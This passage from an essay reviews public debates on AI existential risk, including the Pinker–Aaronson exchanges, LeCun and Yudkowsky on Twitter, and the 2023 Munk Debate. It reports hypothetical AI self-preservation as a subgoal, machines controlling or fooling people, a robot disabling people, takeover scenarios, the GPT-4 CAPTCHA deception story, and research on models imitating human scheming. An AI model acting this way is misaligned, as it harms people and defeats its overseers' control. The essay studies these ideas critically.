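On 21 July, Aaronson (2022) posted a second exchange with Pinker, titled *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin had noticed that Pinker defends the use of *g*, the "general factor" in human intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is a statistical summary of what the scores have in common. Constantin asked why, if *g* measures something real, we shouldn't imagine a machine with far more of it than any human.

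Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people and is irrelevant to AI. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a better engine may well have a better sound system, but nobody could learn from the rating how engines work, or design a "supervehicle" by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant sky-high IQ scores, it had arrived in the 1970s, when short programs could recall strings of digits far better than any person.

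He is right that *g* cannot support a forecast about machines. Old-fashioned programs could also beat people at vocabulary tests and analogies, he noted, but those skills would not help a machine drive a car or find a cure for cancer. The pattern that links human abilities therefore does not automatically carry over to machines. But Aaronson's case never depended on *g*. A single system, OpenAI's GPT-4, also later did well on many different tests. A post that Hoel reproduced in March 2023 lists its high scores on exams for law, graduate admission and many school subjects, though Hoel warned that some of the scores might reflect memorised answers.

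Pinker also said that the word "superintelligence" had a meaning, but he called the concept incoherent in the sense that it is not physically realisable. He compared it to "superpower", which anyone can define as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength. He argued that people would recognise Superman if they met him, but that no single physiology produces all of these powers and athletes would not acquire them by taking more steroids. He listed superintelligence with miracles, perpetual motion machines and square circles.

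Aaronson objected that these examples differ, because a perpetual motion machine is a coherent idea that physics rules out, while a square circle is a contradiction. If Pinker now agreed that people could recognise superintelligence, the remaining dispute was about what physics and engineering allow. Aaronson saw no reason to think the human brain was near the limit. The width of the birth canal restricted its size, it had to run on very little energy, and evolution never selected it for skill at algebraic number theory. This is a better argument than the one about Einstein, because it gives specific limits that don't apply to a machine in a data centre. It doesn't show how much more intelligent than a human a machine could be, or how soon.

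Pinker and Aaronson both acknowledged that they had underestimated neural networks. Pinker conceded in June 2022 that what large networks could do had refuted his intuitions. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write articles, except to show off how well it could imitate people. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), Pinker called it "an alien intelligence" that could do astonishing things, but not in the way a human mind does. Aaronson wrote in a comment that he had "utterly failed to predict the deep learning revolution" (New Savanna's *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022)). He used to tell people that faster computers would be useless without research that might take centuries.

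### Pinker's letters to Hanania

In March 2023 the writer Richard Hanania published an email discussion with Pinker that began with his article on the diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania suggested that arguments about *g* had led people to think of intelligence as a single scale that ranks every species and machine. Pinker wrote that only a clueless engineer would find it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximising its power. This again misses Russell's argument, since his coffee robot disables people without having power as its goal.

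Steven Pinker raised a better objection in a paragraph from the emails reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He complained that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another, so that their ignorance grows with each step. He is right that uncertainty accumulates, since someone who gives six independent steps an 80 per cent chance each should give the conclusion only 26 per cent. But 26 per cent would be a terrifying chance of extinction. To show that the danger is negligible, Pinker would have to argue that some of the steps are very unlikely, and in this paragraph he criticises only the chain as a whole.

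Pinker also wrote that the discussions had lost touch with evolutionary biology and cognitive psychology. Hoel replied that cognitive science, including the ideas in Pinker's *How the Mind Works*, had contributed almost nothing to the systems that now wrote essays. This reasonably answers an appeal to expertise, but a theory that did not help anyone build a machine might still help people judge what the machine can do.

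Mitchell also criticised the people who worried about AI. In a December 2022 essay quoted in Mind Matters (2022), she wrote that the study of AI alignment can look to outsiders like a religion with revered leaders and unquestioned doctrine. She noted that Aaronson himself distinguished "Orthodox" and "Reform" branches of the field.

A few months later Aaronson moved closer to Mitchell's view of intelligence. In an essay on why AI did not terrify him, he questioned Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He thought intelligent people were more likely to choose the moral side, and argued that the Nazis with doctorates were mostly second-rate while the Allies attracted better minds. Hoel offered the Nobel-winning physicist Johannes Stark and the philosopher Martin Heidegger as counterexamples. A few examples cannot settle whether more intelligent people tend to be more moral, but even a strong link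 among people would not refute Bostrom, who claimed only that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible.

Hoel also doubted that good intentions would make a machine safe. It might decide that only happiness matters, and that copies of itself could be happier than people while taking up less room. He thought people's idea of goodness comes from their past as social primates who had to keep helpless young alive. LeCun and Pinker had taken comfort in the idea that machines would not inherit our urge to dominate because they did not evolve, but by the same reasoning they would not inherit our kindness either.

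## 2023: Changed minds after GPT-4, and the Munk Debate

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the same month Pinker was writing to Hanania. Later that month Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed it. LeCun and Andrew Ng argued against it in an online conversation. The transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, contains an argument from the 2019 Facebook thread, that people smart enough to build superintelligent systems are very unlikely to be too stupid to give them good objectives.

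### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

LeCun at first assumed that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with him, agreed with him about extinction. In April he told Aaronson on Facebook that neither thought AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson answered that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had recently said in a video that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. LeCun replied that Bengio was worried about political, economic and environmental disruption, and doubted that he feared a "hard takeoff", in which a machine improves itself too fast for anyone to react. LeCun had some basis for this reading, since the sentence Aaronson quoted from Bengio was about people using powerful tools in catastrophic ways. The exchange appears in the comments under Zvi Mowshowitz's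 *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023).

By the end of May, LeCun could no longer claim Hinton or Bengio as an ally. Hinton left Google at the start of the month to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Bengio then published an essay, "How Rogue AIs May Arise". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but LeCun did not.

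Rudyard Griffiths (2023) interviewed all four speakers before a public debate in Toronto that June. LeCun told him that Hinton had changed his mind after "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier. According to LeCun, Hinton used to think human-level machines were 50 or 100 years away but now thought they might be 20 years away, so he had started to worry about consequences that others had long been considering. LeCun also thought Hinton wrongly believed that an intelligent system would necessarily dominate. This account comes from an opponent, though a friendly one who had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s.

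Bengio gave a similar reason for changing his mind about the danger of superhuman AI. He told Griffiths that the recent advances that had persuaded him "were not even scientific advances", only the result of more computing power and data. That could make them more worrying, because a company with enough money can buy more computers without waiting for a new idea. He thought the systems still lacked what he called System 2, the slow, deliberate reasoning that people use to check their first thoughts. Many researchers were working on it, and he did not know whether they would need a few years or decades. He said he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because governments had taken decades to do "not much" about climate change.

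His view of machine motives changed less than his view of the timing. In 2019 he summarised, without rejecting, Russell's argument that dangerous behaviour can arise from subgoals without any instinct to dominate. But he expected people to cope with the problem, and agreed with LeCun that machines that might resist shutdown were far off. In 2023 he made the argument about subgoals himself. He had already worried in 2019 that one greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous system.

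Two of Bengio's points were new. He told Griffiths that he should have paid more attention to the link between intelligence and power, which he had only thought through in the last few months. He also drew the opposite lesson from evolution to LeCun, who argued that machines will not inherit our wish to dominate. Bengio said that evolution gave people many mechanisms that restrain them, and that because these are hard to decipher and put into machines, engineers might copy human intellectual abilities without all the "guardrails".

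Bengio's essay on rogue AIs set this out as a chain of hypotheses. The brain is a machine, so engineers can in principle build something as intelligent. A computer that learned as well as a person would overtake people, because computers can share what they learn and take in far more data. Such a system could be catastrophically dangerous if it acted on its own in pursuit of goals that left out human welfare. None of these steps requires the machine to be hostile. Bengio also considered people who would give a machine destructive goals on purpose. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself.

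### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter

LeCun argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter that April. Mowshowitz copied the exchange into a blog post, along with LeCun's replies to Musk and Tegmark from the same days, and readers critiqued it in the comments. LeCun called the hard takeoff "utterly impossible". He repeated his line from 2019 that until somebody had a half-credible design, they were discussing the sex of angels. He wrote that, at worst, people would not find a good way to make the machines safe and so would not deploy them. He also called it preposterous that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over or would destroy humanity through negligence, because "they would have to be specifically designed to do so".

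One commenter separated two claims in LeCun's posts: that there is no threat, and that people will see any threat coming and stop. The commenter thought the second was closer to LeCun's real view, which left room to argue about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop. This is a fair reading, and LeCun's "worst that can happen" depends on people both recognising the danger in time and stopping. Suppose a company tests a system for six months, finds nothing wrong and releases it, and the dangerous behaviour first appears in the ninth month. Keeping unsafe systems off the market would not help, because nobody knew this one was unsafe. It would also fail if one company held back and its competitor did not.

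LeCun had suggested that people could keep advanced AI under control much as laws control corporations, a comparison he had also used against Russell. Yudkowsky replied that people "scale very poorly". He doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every dimension. If he was right, a corporation is not superintelligent in the sense that worried him, and governments' ability to regulate corporations is little evidence that people could control a superintelligent AI.

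Yudkowsky's example was a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a large group of players led by four grandmasters. He granted that Meta's employees, armed with spears, could overrun a lone defender. A commenter objected that most economic work is less like chess than like an army, where twice as many people can do about twice as much. Each was right about some tasks. A thousand employees looking for a loophole in a tax law may find nothing cleverer than the best single idea among them, but if they each lay a hundred bricks, the company gets a hundred thousand bricks. Yudkowsky was thinking of the first kind of task, but a program that could also copy itself would have an advantage in the second.

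Other parts of the exchange were personal and had no bearing on what a machine would do. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky answered that a senior employee of Facebook had contributed to "a *lot* of cases of teenage depression". LeCun also wrote that doing a PhD and getting papers through peer review teaches scientists not to delude themselves, a pointed remark, since Yudkowsky has no degree.

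### The debate in Toronto

Two months later, on 22 June 2023, LeCun made his case in front of an audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. He and Mitchell argued against the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat", which Bengio and Tegmark supported. The event sold out, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Each speaker had six minutes for an opening statement and then gave a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion and four closing statements followed, as Karl von Wendt (2023) describes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

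Griffiths, again the moderator, used Bostrom's definition of existential risk, according to *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of the recording. The definition covers both the extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential for a good future, so an AI could be an existential threat without killing everybody.

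### Tegmark and Bengio for the motion

In his interview with Griffiths, Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out. In one, a machine relentlessly pursues a goal that does not match ours. He compared this to people cutting down a rainforest for money and driving the species there extinct as a by-product. In another, the machine obeys its owner perfectly, but the owner, like a mass shooter, wants to kill as many people as possible.

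Tegmark called the third way the most obvious and complained that people rarely discuss it. In his scenario, companies that replace their workers with AI outcompete those that don't, and companies with AI chief executives then outcompete those with human ones. The same happens with armies and governments, until people are no longer in charge and nobody needs them.

This third scenario makes the long argument about machine motives unnecessary, because people decide at every step to hand something over. The outcome is the same whether machines are more like chimpanzees or orangutans. But Tegmark moved quickly from loss of control to extinction, saying that if people are neither needed nor in control, it is "pretty obvious that that could end badly". A reader of von Wendt's post pointed out that pets are not in control either, and they are not extinct. But cats do well because their owners like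 them, so the comparison brings back the question of what the machines would want. Tegmark could also answer with Bostrom's definition, under which permanently losing control, and with it any chance of the future people would have chosen, could count as existential even if everyone lived in comfort.

Mitchell thought the scenario would not happen, and told Griffiths she saw no evidence that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace everything people do. According to Video Highlight, her side also argued on stage that people had adapted to writing and calculators without losing their agency. Her opponents replied that when machines became stronger than people, workers moved from physical to mental jobs, and that if machines surpassed people at both, workers would have nowhere left to move. That is a good reply if superhuman AI arrives, but Mitchell doubted it would in the foreseeable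 future.

On stage, Tegmark also responded to LeCun's advice to improve AI by trial and error. He argued that the "blast radius" of technology grows as it becomes more powerful, from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, and that people can learn by trial and error only while they can survive the errors. He wanted AI companies to prove that a powerful system was safe before releasing it, as drug companies must.

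Bengio's main concern was misuse. He told Griffiths that once AI smarter than people was powerful and easy to get, it was "almost certain" that somebody would instruct it in ways that could lead to a major catastrophe, out of malice or a misunderstanding of AI. He also explained why a machine might cause harm that nobody had asked for. When Griffiths remarked that an AI would hardly attack someone for looking at it the wrong way across a bar, Bengio answered that for almost any goal "a very useful subgoal is self-preservation". To survive and succeed, he said, a machine might need to control its surroundings, including people, and it might please or fool them to do so. He added that it is very hard to tell a machine exactly what people intend.

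Bengio gave Omohundro's argument in about a minute and left out its conditions. He went from saying that self-preservation is useful to describing what happens "once you have" it as a goal. But as the coffee robot example shows, whether a machine should protect itself depends on what it would give up by doing so. Gallow and Thorstad later objected to the same step from "useful" to "likely". Bengio concluded more cautiously that there were many scenarios nobody fully understood, and he asked people to study them instead of denying that they were possible.

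### LeCun and Mitchell against it

LeCun told Griffiths that making AI safe was "just another engineering problem", like making turbojets safe. He said nobody could yet explain how to do it because nobody had invented the kind of AI that would reach human level, and he compared demanding an answer to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He did not think human-level AI would emerge one day when somebody switched on a machine. He expected engineers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and make them smarter step by step. On stage he described starting at about the level of a mouse, according to Video Highlight.

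LeCun said that if nobody could make such machines safe, "we're just not going to build it." He cited the nuclear-powered cars of the 1950s and Project Orion, an American plan for a nuclear-powered rocket, both of which were abandoned as too dangerous. These are real cases of restraint, but a country lost very little by doing without nuclear cars. In the same decades, the United States and the Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons, knowing how dangerous they were, because each feared falling behind the other. Tegmark's companies and armies would face that same pressure.

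LeCun also repeated his argument that people, like chimpanzees and unlike orangutans, seek dominance because of how they evolved. He said engineers would build machines "to be subservient to us" with no desire to dominate. But a machine without that desire would not necessarily be subservient, just as an orangutan may have no wish to rule and still not take orders. If the drive to dominate comes only from evolution, engineers can leave it out without any effort, but they would have to design obedience.

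LeCun had in mind a design he called objective-driven AI. Video Highlight's summary describes a system that chooses its behaviour according to a set of objectives and safety constraints, with emotions such as empathy built in. He contrasted it with language models such as ChatGPT, which he considered "intrinsically unsafe" and expected to see replaced within five years. He admitted to Griffiths that nobody had built the new design, "so we don't know if it works", and a few sentences later said, "I have a solution. So I'm not worried."

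It is reasonable to be hopeful about LeCun's design, and his plan to test it on weak systems first is sensible. But an untested design is only a reason to think that safety may be possible, and LeCun was using it to support the claim that the risk is negligible. The safety constraints would also have to cover whatever plans the machine could come up with, whereas the coffee robot's penalty stopped it from hurting people but not from locking the kitchen door.

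LeCun said misuse had been a legitimate concern since an early human first picked up a bone as a weapon. But he argued that good people are more numerous and better funded than bad ones, so they will have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. According to Video Highlight, he granted on stage that the attacker sometimes has the advantage, but saw no reason to think this would always be true of AI.

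His example works because a social network can tolerate some failures. If a filter catches 95 per cent of 1,000 hateful posts, 50 get through and the network keeps running. But if ten groups each tried to release an engineered virus, and the defenders had a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of at least one attack succeeding would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Having the better AI is reassuring only if the defence is nearly perfect or a single successful attack would not be a disaster.

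Mitchell answered this worry differently. She told Griffiths that bad actors were the only plausible route to an existential threat, but she did not believe AI gave them any special new power to destroy humanity. On stage she said that terrorists can already find out how to make weapons online. Mitchell, who studies complex systems, argued that they are resilient as well as fragile. A plot to kill everybody would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology. That makes extinction by terrorism very hard, though an attack could be the worst in history and still fall far short of extinction. Mitchell would not have counted such an attack as existential, and by Bostrom's definition she would be right.

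Mitchell mainly argued that current AI systems are tools that "have no desires" and no agency of their own, and that we can hardly help seeing a mind behind them because they use our language. As an example, she cited a story, which she said *The New York Times* had reported, that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep programs out) and had lied to the worker about why it needed help. She had looked into the story for her newsletter, and said that GPT-4 could not hire anyone or even reach the web. By her account, a person had typed everything in, asked the model how it would solve a CAPTCHA, and then suggested using a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs.

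If Mitchell's account is right, the story is poor evidence that GPT-4 had plans of its own, but it is still some evidence that the model could help a person deceive someone, which bears on misuse. Her general point about agency also described AI systems as they were in 2023. According to Video Highlight, the other side replied on stage that people can wrap a chatbot in a second program that gives it goals. Bengio agreed that GPT-4 was not itself the danger, so he and Mitchell disagreed less about the systems of the time than the debate format suggested.

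Mitchell also repeated her 2019 argument that a machine smarter than people in every respect would understand what they meant by a request, now presenting it as the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". Tegmark replied on stage that intelligence is a tool that can serve good or bad ends, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. One of von Wendt's readers thought Mitchell's opponents should have said more directly that the machine would understand our intentions and not care about them.

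### How large a risk counts?

The speakers never agreed on how likely a catastrophe had to be for the resolution to be true. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a later forum post, notes that Tegmark said "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent," while LeCun called the risk negligible. Both can be right, because a negligible risk can still be above zero. LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. If any risk above zero were enough, the motion would be almost impossible to defeat, and it would apply to a great many other technologies.

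Tegmark's actual estimate was much higher, and von Wendt put it at over 10 per cent in a table of the speakers' positions. The table originally gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 per cent, but Bengio wrote in to explain that his figure was the probability of superhuman AI, not of a catastrophe. He had got it by asking reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop to raise their hands, and most of them knew little or nothing about AI safety.

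The correction matters because the chance that superhuman AI arrives can be much higher than the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe. If it has a 30 per cent chance of arriving, and a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the overall risk is 3 per cent. An informal show of hands is also weak evidence about whether superhuman AI will arrive, particularly when the people voting work on the technology. But Bengio's researchers had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger, since he had asked them about progress and most had hardly thought about safety.

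LeCun and Mitchell both thought the risk was tiny, but for different reasons. LeCun thought human-level AI could come within a couple of decades and that people would make it safe. Mitchell thought it was too far away to worry about. The motion fails if either of them is right, so having two independent reasons helps their side. Suppose Mitchell has a 70 per cent chance of being right about the timing, and LeCun has a 90 per cent chance of being right about safety if she is wrong. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.1, again 3 per cent. For the risk to be about as small as that from an asteroid, it would have to be almost certain that at least one of them was right.

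Bengio tried to turn LeCun's position against him on stage, saying that if LeCun was proposing solutions to the safety problem, then "there is a problem that needs to be fixed". The 2025 post defends LeCun as advocating a gradual, experimental approach to AI safety, not opposing it, and adds that this approach might turn out to be the most realistic one. It suggests that a resolution about slowing down research, or about publishing the most advanced models openly, would have produced a better debate, and that a better second opponent would have been someone who expected human-level AI and could argue that it would be easy to make safe.

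### The vote

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system failed during the second vote at the end. According to Video Highlight, the moderator asked for a show of hands, provisionally called the result a draw, and promised to email ticket holders a ballot. Von Wendt counted the hands visible behind the stage in the video and found almost a tie.

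He first reported a final result of 61 to 39. A reader then copied the completed count, 64 to 36, from the organisers' website. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives a swing of three points and names LeCun and Mitchell's team as the winner. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a gain of four points, and rounding could explain the difference. If support fell from 67.4 to 63.6 per cent, for example, the change would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded percentages, 67 and 64, would differ by three.

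LeCun and Mitchell won because the winner of a Munk Debate is the side that gains votes, but almost two-thirds of those who voted at the end still considered AI an existential threat.

It is hard to say whether the debate changed anybody's mind, because the second vote may have come from a different set of people. Suppose 1,000 people voted beforehand, 670 for and 330 against, and nobody changed their mind. If half of the first group and 57 per cent of the second answered the email, the count would be 335 to 188, which is 64 to 36. Von Wendt could not find a number of respondents published by the organisers. If each vote had been a random sample of 500 people from an audience whose opinion stayed the same, the two results would differ by three points or more about one time in three.

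The figures also do not show that few people changed their minds. Munk Debates (2023) announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is the net change. Out of every 100 people, 20 might have turned against the motion while 17 turned in favour of it, and support would still have fallen from 67 to 64. The organisers would have needed to match each person's two votes to know how many switched. The 92 per cent figure does not settle this, because it counts everyone who said they could change their minds, whether or not they later did.

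Even a reliable shift in the vote would have been hard to interpret. One of von Wendt's readers suspected that an audience would give much the same first answer about any unfamiliar technology, such as gene editing, and that hearing two pairs of clever people disagree pushes everyone towards 50–50, whatever the speakers say. Nobody tested this, but a fall from 67 to 64 percent fits it. The audience had also chosen to buy tickets, so their votes are weak evidence of public opinion.

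Von Wendt supported the motion, and said he would have been among the 8 per cent who did not expect to change their minds. He thought LeCun and Mitchell had the weaker arguments but came across well. He guessed that Mitchell's outright dismissal had made LeCun look moderate, and that Bengio might have benefited in the same way from a more extreme partner such as Yudkowsky, though he admitted that this was highly speculative. One reader thought instead that LeCun and Mitchell made the best points and that Tegmark attacked straw men, but still moved slightly towards Bengio because LeCun and Mitchell had told him nothing new.

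### How the sides talked past each other

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and also supports the motion, gave the most careful analysis. In *Munk AI debate* (Byrnes, 2023), he identified five ways the speakers had talked past each other.

The first concerns whether to count people's future efforts to prevent a disaster. Fires rarely spread through whole cities, because fire departments and building codes stop them. An outsider can say that such fires are not much of a problem, while a fire chief thinks about them all the time. LeCun spoke like the outsider when he said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that somebody would solve it. Byrnes thought this difference caused only a little of the confusion. It does explain Bengio's remark about LeCun's solutions, because Bengio counted a problem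 that people expect to solve as a threat and LeCun did not.

Second, the speakers kept arguing about dates and language models, although the resolution mentioned neither. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years and saw language models as a reason to think so. LeCun accepted similar dates for human-level AI but expected it to come from another kind of research, such as his own. Mitchell rejected both. Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers saw a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, everybody would call it an existential threat. He was annoyed that Bengio, who was on his side, nearly gave the impression that the risk was worth worrying about only if the machines were less than 20 years away. Bengio had told Griffiths, however, that people should start work whether the machines were three or 30 years off.

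Byrnes's third complaint was that both sides chose their words partly to suggest who was sensible and who was not. His fourth was that all four speakers and the moderator drifted from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it. He pointed out that somebody can think alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to bring back Prohibition, and he himself was mildly against the proposed ban on training large models. His fifth complaint was about Mitchell's claim that talk of extinction distracts from current harms, which he thought assumed the resolution was false instead of arguing against it.

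Byrnes also looked for the beliefs that LeCun's and Mitchell's conclusions depended on. For LeCun, he thought it was LeCun's belief that he roughly knew how to build a subservient human-level AI. Byrnes had studied the proposal and expected it to produce machines that pursued their own interests with "callous disregard for humanity". If Byrnes was right, LeCun's answer about bad actors would also fail, because nobody would know how to make the powerful, obedient AI that good people would need to defend themselves. This is a technical disagreement about one design, and experiments could do more to settle it than arguments about chimpanzees.

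He listed several beliefs for Mitchell. He thought nobody should be 99 per cent sure that a given kind of AI is more than 30 years away. Thirty years earlier, deep learning had been an obscure corner of the field, and in 2023 researchers were already working on causal reasoning, physical intuition and other abilities that Mitchell might say language models lacked. He also thought 30 years was well within the foreseeable future, since people plan that far ahead for retirement and climate change. He gave intelligent sociopaths as an example of minds that understand people's values without sharing them.

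Finally, Byrnes responded to Mitchell, who had insisted on stage that claims about AI threats should rest on science and data. He asked what people would say if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships getting closer every year. Nobody could produce a tested mathematical model of what the aliens would do, he argued, but it would be wrong to call the danger obviously negligible. The example shows that a risk can be real before anyone has measured it, but it favors his side because the astronomers can see the ships. Mitchell rejected her opponents' view that chatbots were an early sign of superintelligence.

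According to the episode description of *Munk Debate on AI commentary* (Scarfe and Foster, 2023), Tim Scarfe, a podcast host, and David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative deep learning, strongly agreed with Mitchell that stories of malevolent or misguided superintelligence were speculation. They thought Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for extinction, and that Bengio had no evidence that machines would necessarily come to want to preserve themselves. They agreed with LeCun that AI was still narrow, but found him too general about what current systems lack and why nobody should fear superintelligence in the near future.

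Scarfe and Foster's criticism of Tegmark is fair on the step from losing control to extinction. Their criticism of Bengio was partly aimed at a claim he had not made, that AI would have a humanlike desire for self-preservation. He had called self-preservation a useful subgoal. They concluded that nobody on stage had shown existing AI to be an existential threat, but Bengio had said before the debate that he did not think it was one. They also accepted that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence, and said the question was how and when. Anyone who accepts that cannot settle the matter by looking only at the systems of 2023, and needs to explain why later ones would be safe. Of the four debaters, only LeCun offered such an explanation, and Scarfe and Foster wanted more detail than he gave.

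## What each side meant by anthropomorphism

Like Scarfe and Foster, people in these debates often answered claims their opponents had not made, partly because they used the charge of anthropomorphism, or something very like it, for at least five different mistakes. Russell, for example, did not use the word in the Facebook thread, but he too complained that his opponents assumed that something true of people was also true of machines.

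| Mistake | Who made the charge | Against whom | Inference it blocks | Had the target made it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving machines evolved human drives | Pinker, LeCun, Zador | People who fear a takeover | People compete for power, so intelligent machines will too | Some had, but not Omohundro, Bostrom or Russell |
| Seeing agency and desires in programs that have none | Mitchell | The press, and people alarmed by chatbots | It talks like a person, so it has aims of its own | Some press reports had; Bengio had not |
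| Treating intelligence as one human-scaled quantity | Pinker | Aaronson and others working on AI safety | A machine ahead of us at some things will be ahead at everything | Popular talk often does; Aaronson's main example does not |
| Assuming that harm requires malice or emotion | Russell | LeCun and Zador | A machine has no urge to dominate, so it will not take control | Yes, in their essay; LeCun later relied on safeguards |
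| Expecting human common sense or decency | Russell and other writers on risk | Brooks and Mitchell | A machine clever enough to be dangerous would care what people want | Mitchell had, and gave reasons |

### Human drives and human malice

In a remark that Russell quoted in 2019, LeCun objected to attributing human drives to machines: "There is no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts, jealousy, etc." This is a good answer to the prediction that machines will turn on us because ambitious people turn on each other. It also rebuts the film scenario in which a computer becomes conscious and wants to rule.

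Some people did predict that machines would have human drives, as Pinker's criticism assumed. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, published in the same Edge collection as Pinker's essay, Hillis (2015) wrote that thinking machines will, like us, be "ambitious, hungry for power". He thought it was in the nature of intelligence to grow. But the argument from subgoals does not rely on any human trait, so assuming that machines lack human drives does not weaken it.

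Russell made this point by listing what his coffee robot lacked: "No hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions". He was accusing LeCun and Zador of assuming that a machine must have feelings to be a threat. That is slightly unfair, because their Scientific American essay counts failures in life-critical systems, which involve no feelings, among the real risks of AI. They assumed only that a machine must want control to take it. They asked why a sentient AI would want to take over the world and answered, "It wouldn't." The coffee robot is a counterexample to their assumption, but it does not answer LeCun's later argument that engineers would add safeguards. The strength of that argument does not depend on whether the machine has feelings.

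Russell's wording sometimes invited the charge of anthropomorphism he was rejecting. In the 2019 article he wrote that a machine will have "those emotions anyway, as subgoals" of whatever objective people give it. Anyone who took this literally could fairly accuse him of giving machines human drives, because emotions and subgoals can lead to different behavior. A frightened animal may keep running long after the danger has passed, but a robot has no reason to protect itself once doing so stops helping with its task.

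Language models weaken the argument from ancestry in a way that LeCun and Zador did not consider in 2019. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues point out that people are always scheming to deceive others, gather resources or gain power. Language models learn from text that describes how people do this. Summerfield and colleagues think models could copy and generalise these strategies, as they do other complex planning, and that later safety training may only partly suppress them.

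A model that grabbed power because it imitated humans would have got the behaviour indirectly from evolution. Predicting this would not be projection, because there is a known way for the machine to acquire the human behaviour. This is only a possibility in principle, but it brings back something close to the Terminator scenario. The argument that machines would not seek power because they did not evolve had seemed to rule that scenario out.

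### Agency in a chatbot

Mitchell saw anthropomorphism in how people viewed the systems they were already using. She told Griffiths that whatever we project onto other humans, "we project it onto these systems even if it's not really there". She gave the example of the story about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, and said a person had been guiding the model.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on AI "scheming" has repeated some of the mistakes of earlier research on ape language, relying on anecdotes and lacking proper control conditions. In the 1970s the psychologist Herb Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, hoping that Nim would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. Terrace later reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only requested an orange. Terrace also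 asked whether a simpler explanation was enough, such as that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got a treat.

Summerfield and colleagues also separated capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do without being asked. If Mitchell's account is right, the CAPTCHA story is at most evidence about capability. The group thought the experiments so far were too weak to support strong claims that the models were dangerous or harmless, and wanted better ones because they took the risk seriously.

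Whether a program has desires also depends on how much the word implies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that experts who describe AI in terms of intentions can end up assuming the understanding or agency that is in dispute. Someone who says flatly that a program wants nothing may be assuming that it lacks them. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish mental states that we can understand in undemanding terms, such as beliefs and desires, from demanding ones such as conscious experience. They argue that people can provisionally attribute the undemanding kind to chatbots, as we do to animals, but should be much more careful about consciousness. They also argue that pointing to a model's failures, or to how it came to behave as it does, can weaken the case for a mind but does not refute it.

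The argument from subgoals assumes desire only in the weaker sense, which does not require feelings. Pinker himself described motivation in 2015 as "a kind of feedback and control", which does not require them either. One could test for this kind of desire by blocking a system's usual way of getting a result and seeing whether it finds another. There is little opportunity to do this with a chatbot that answers one question and then waits for the next. Summerfield and colleagues report that by 2025 an AI agent working on a coding problem might decide to download a software library that nobody had mentioned, and do so without supervision. The download is a harmless subgoal, and describing it as one does not require attributing feelings to the agent.

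Mitchell had limited her claim to "right now", and told Griffiths she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years. Within that limit, her charge of anthropomorphism was a good one against journalists who wrote as if GPT-4 were plotting. It did not rebut Bengio's worry about GPT-4's successors, because what people wrongly saw in the chatbots of 2023 is not evidence about what engineers will build later.

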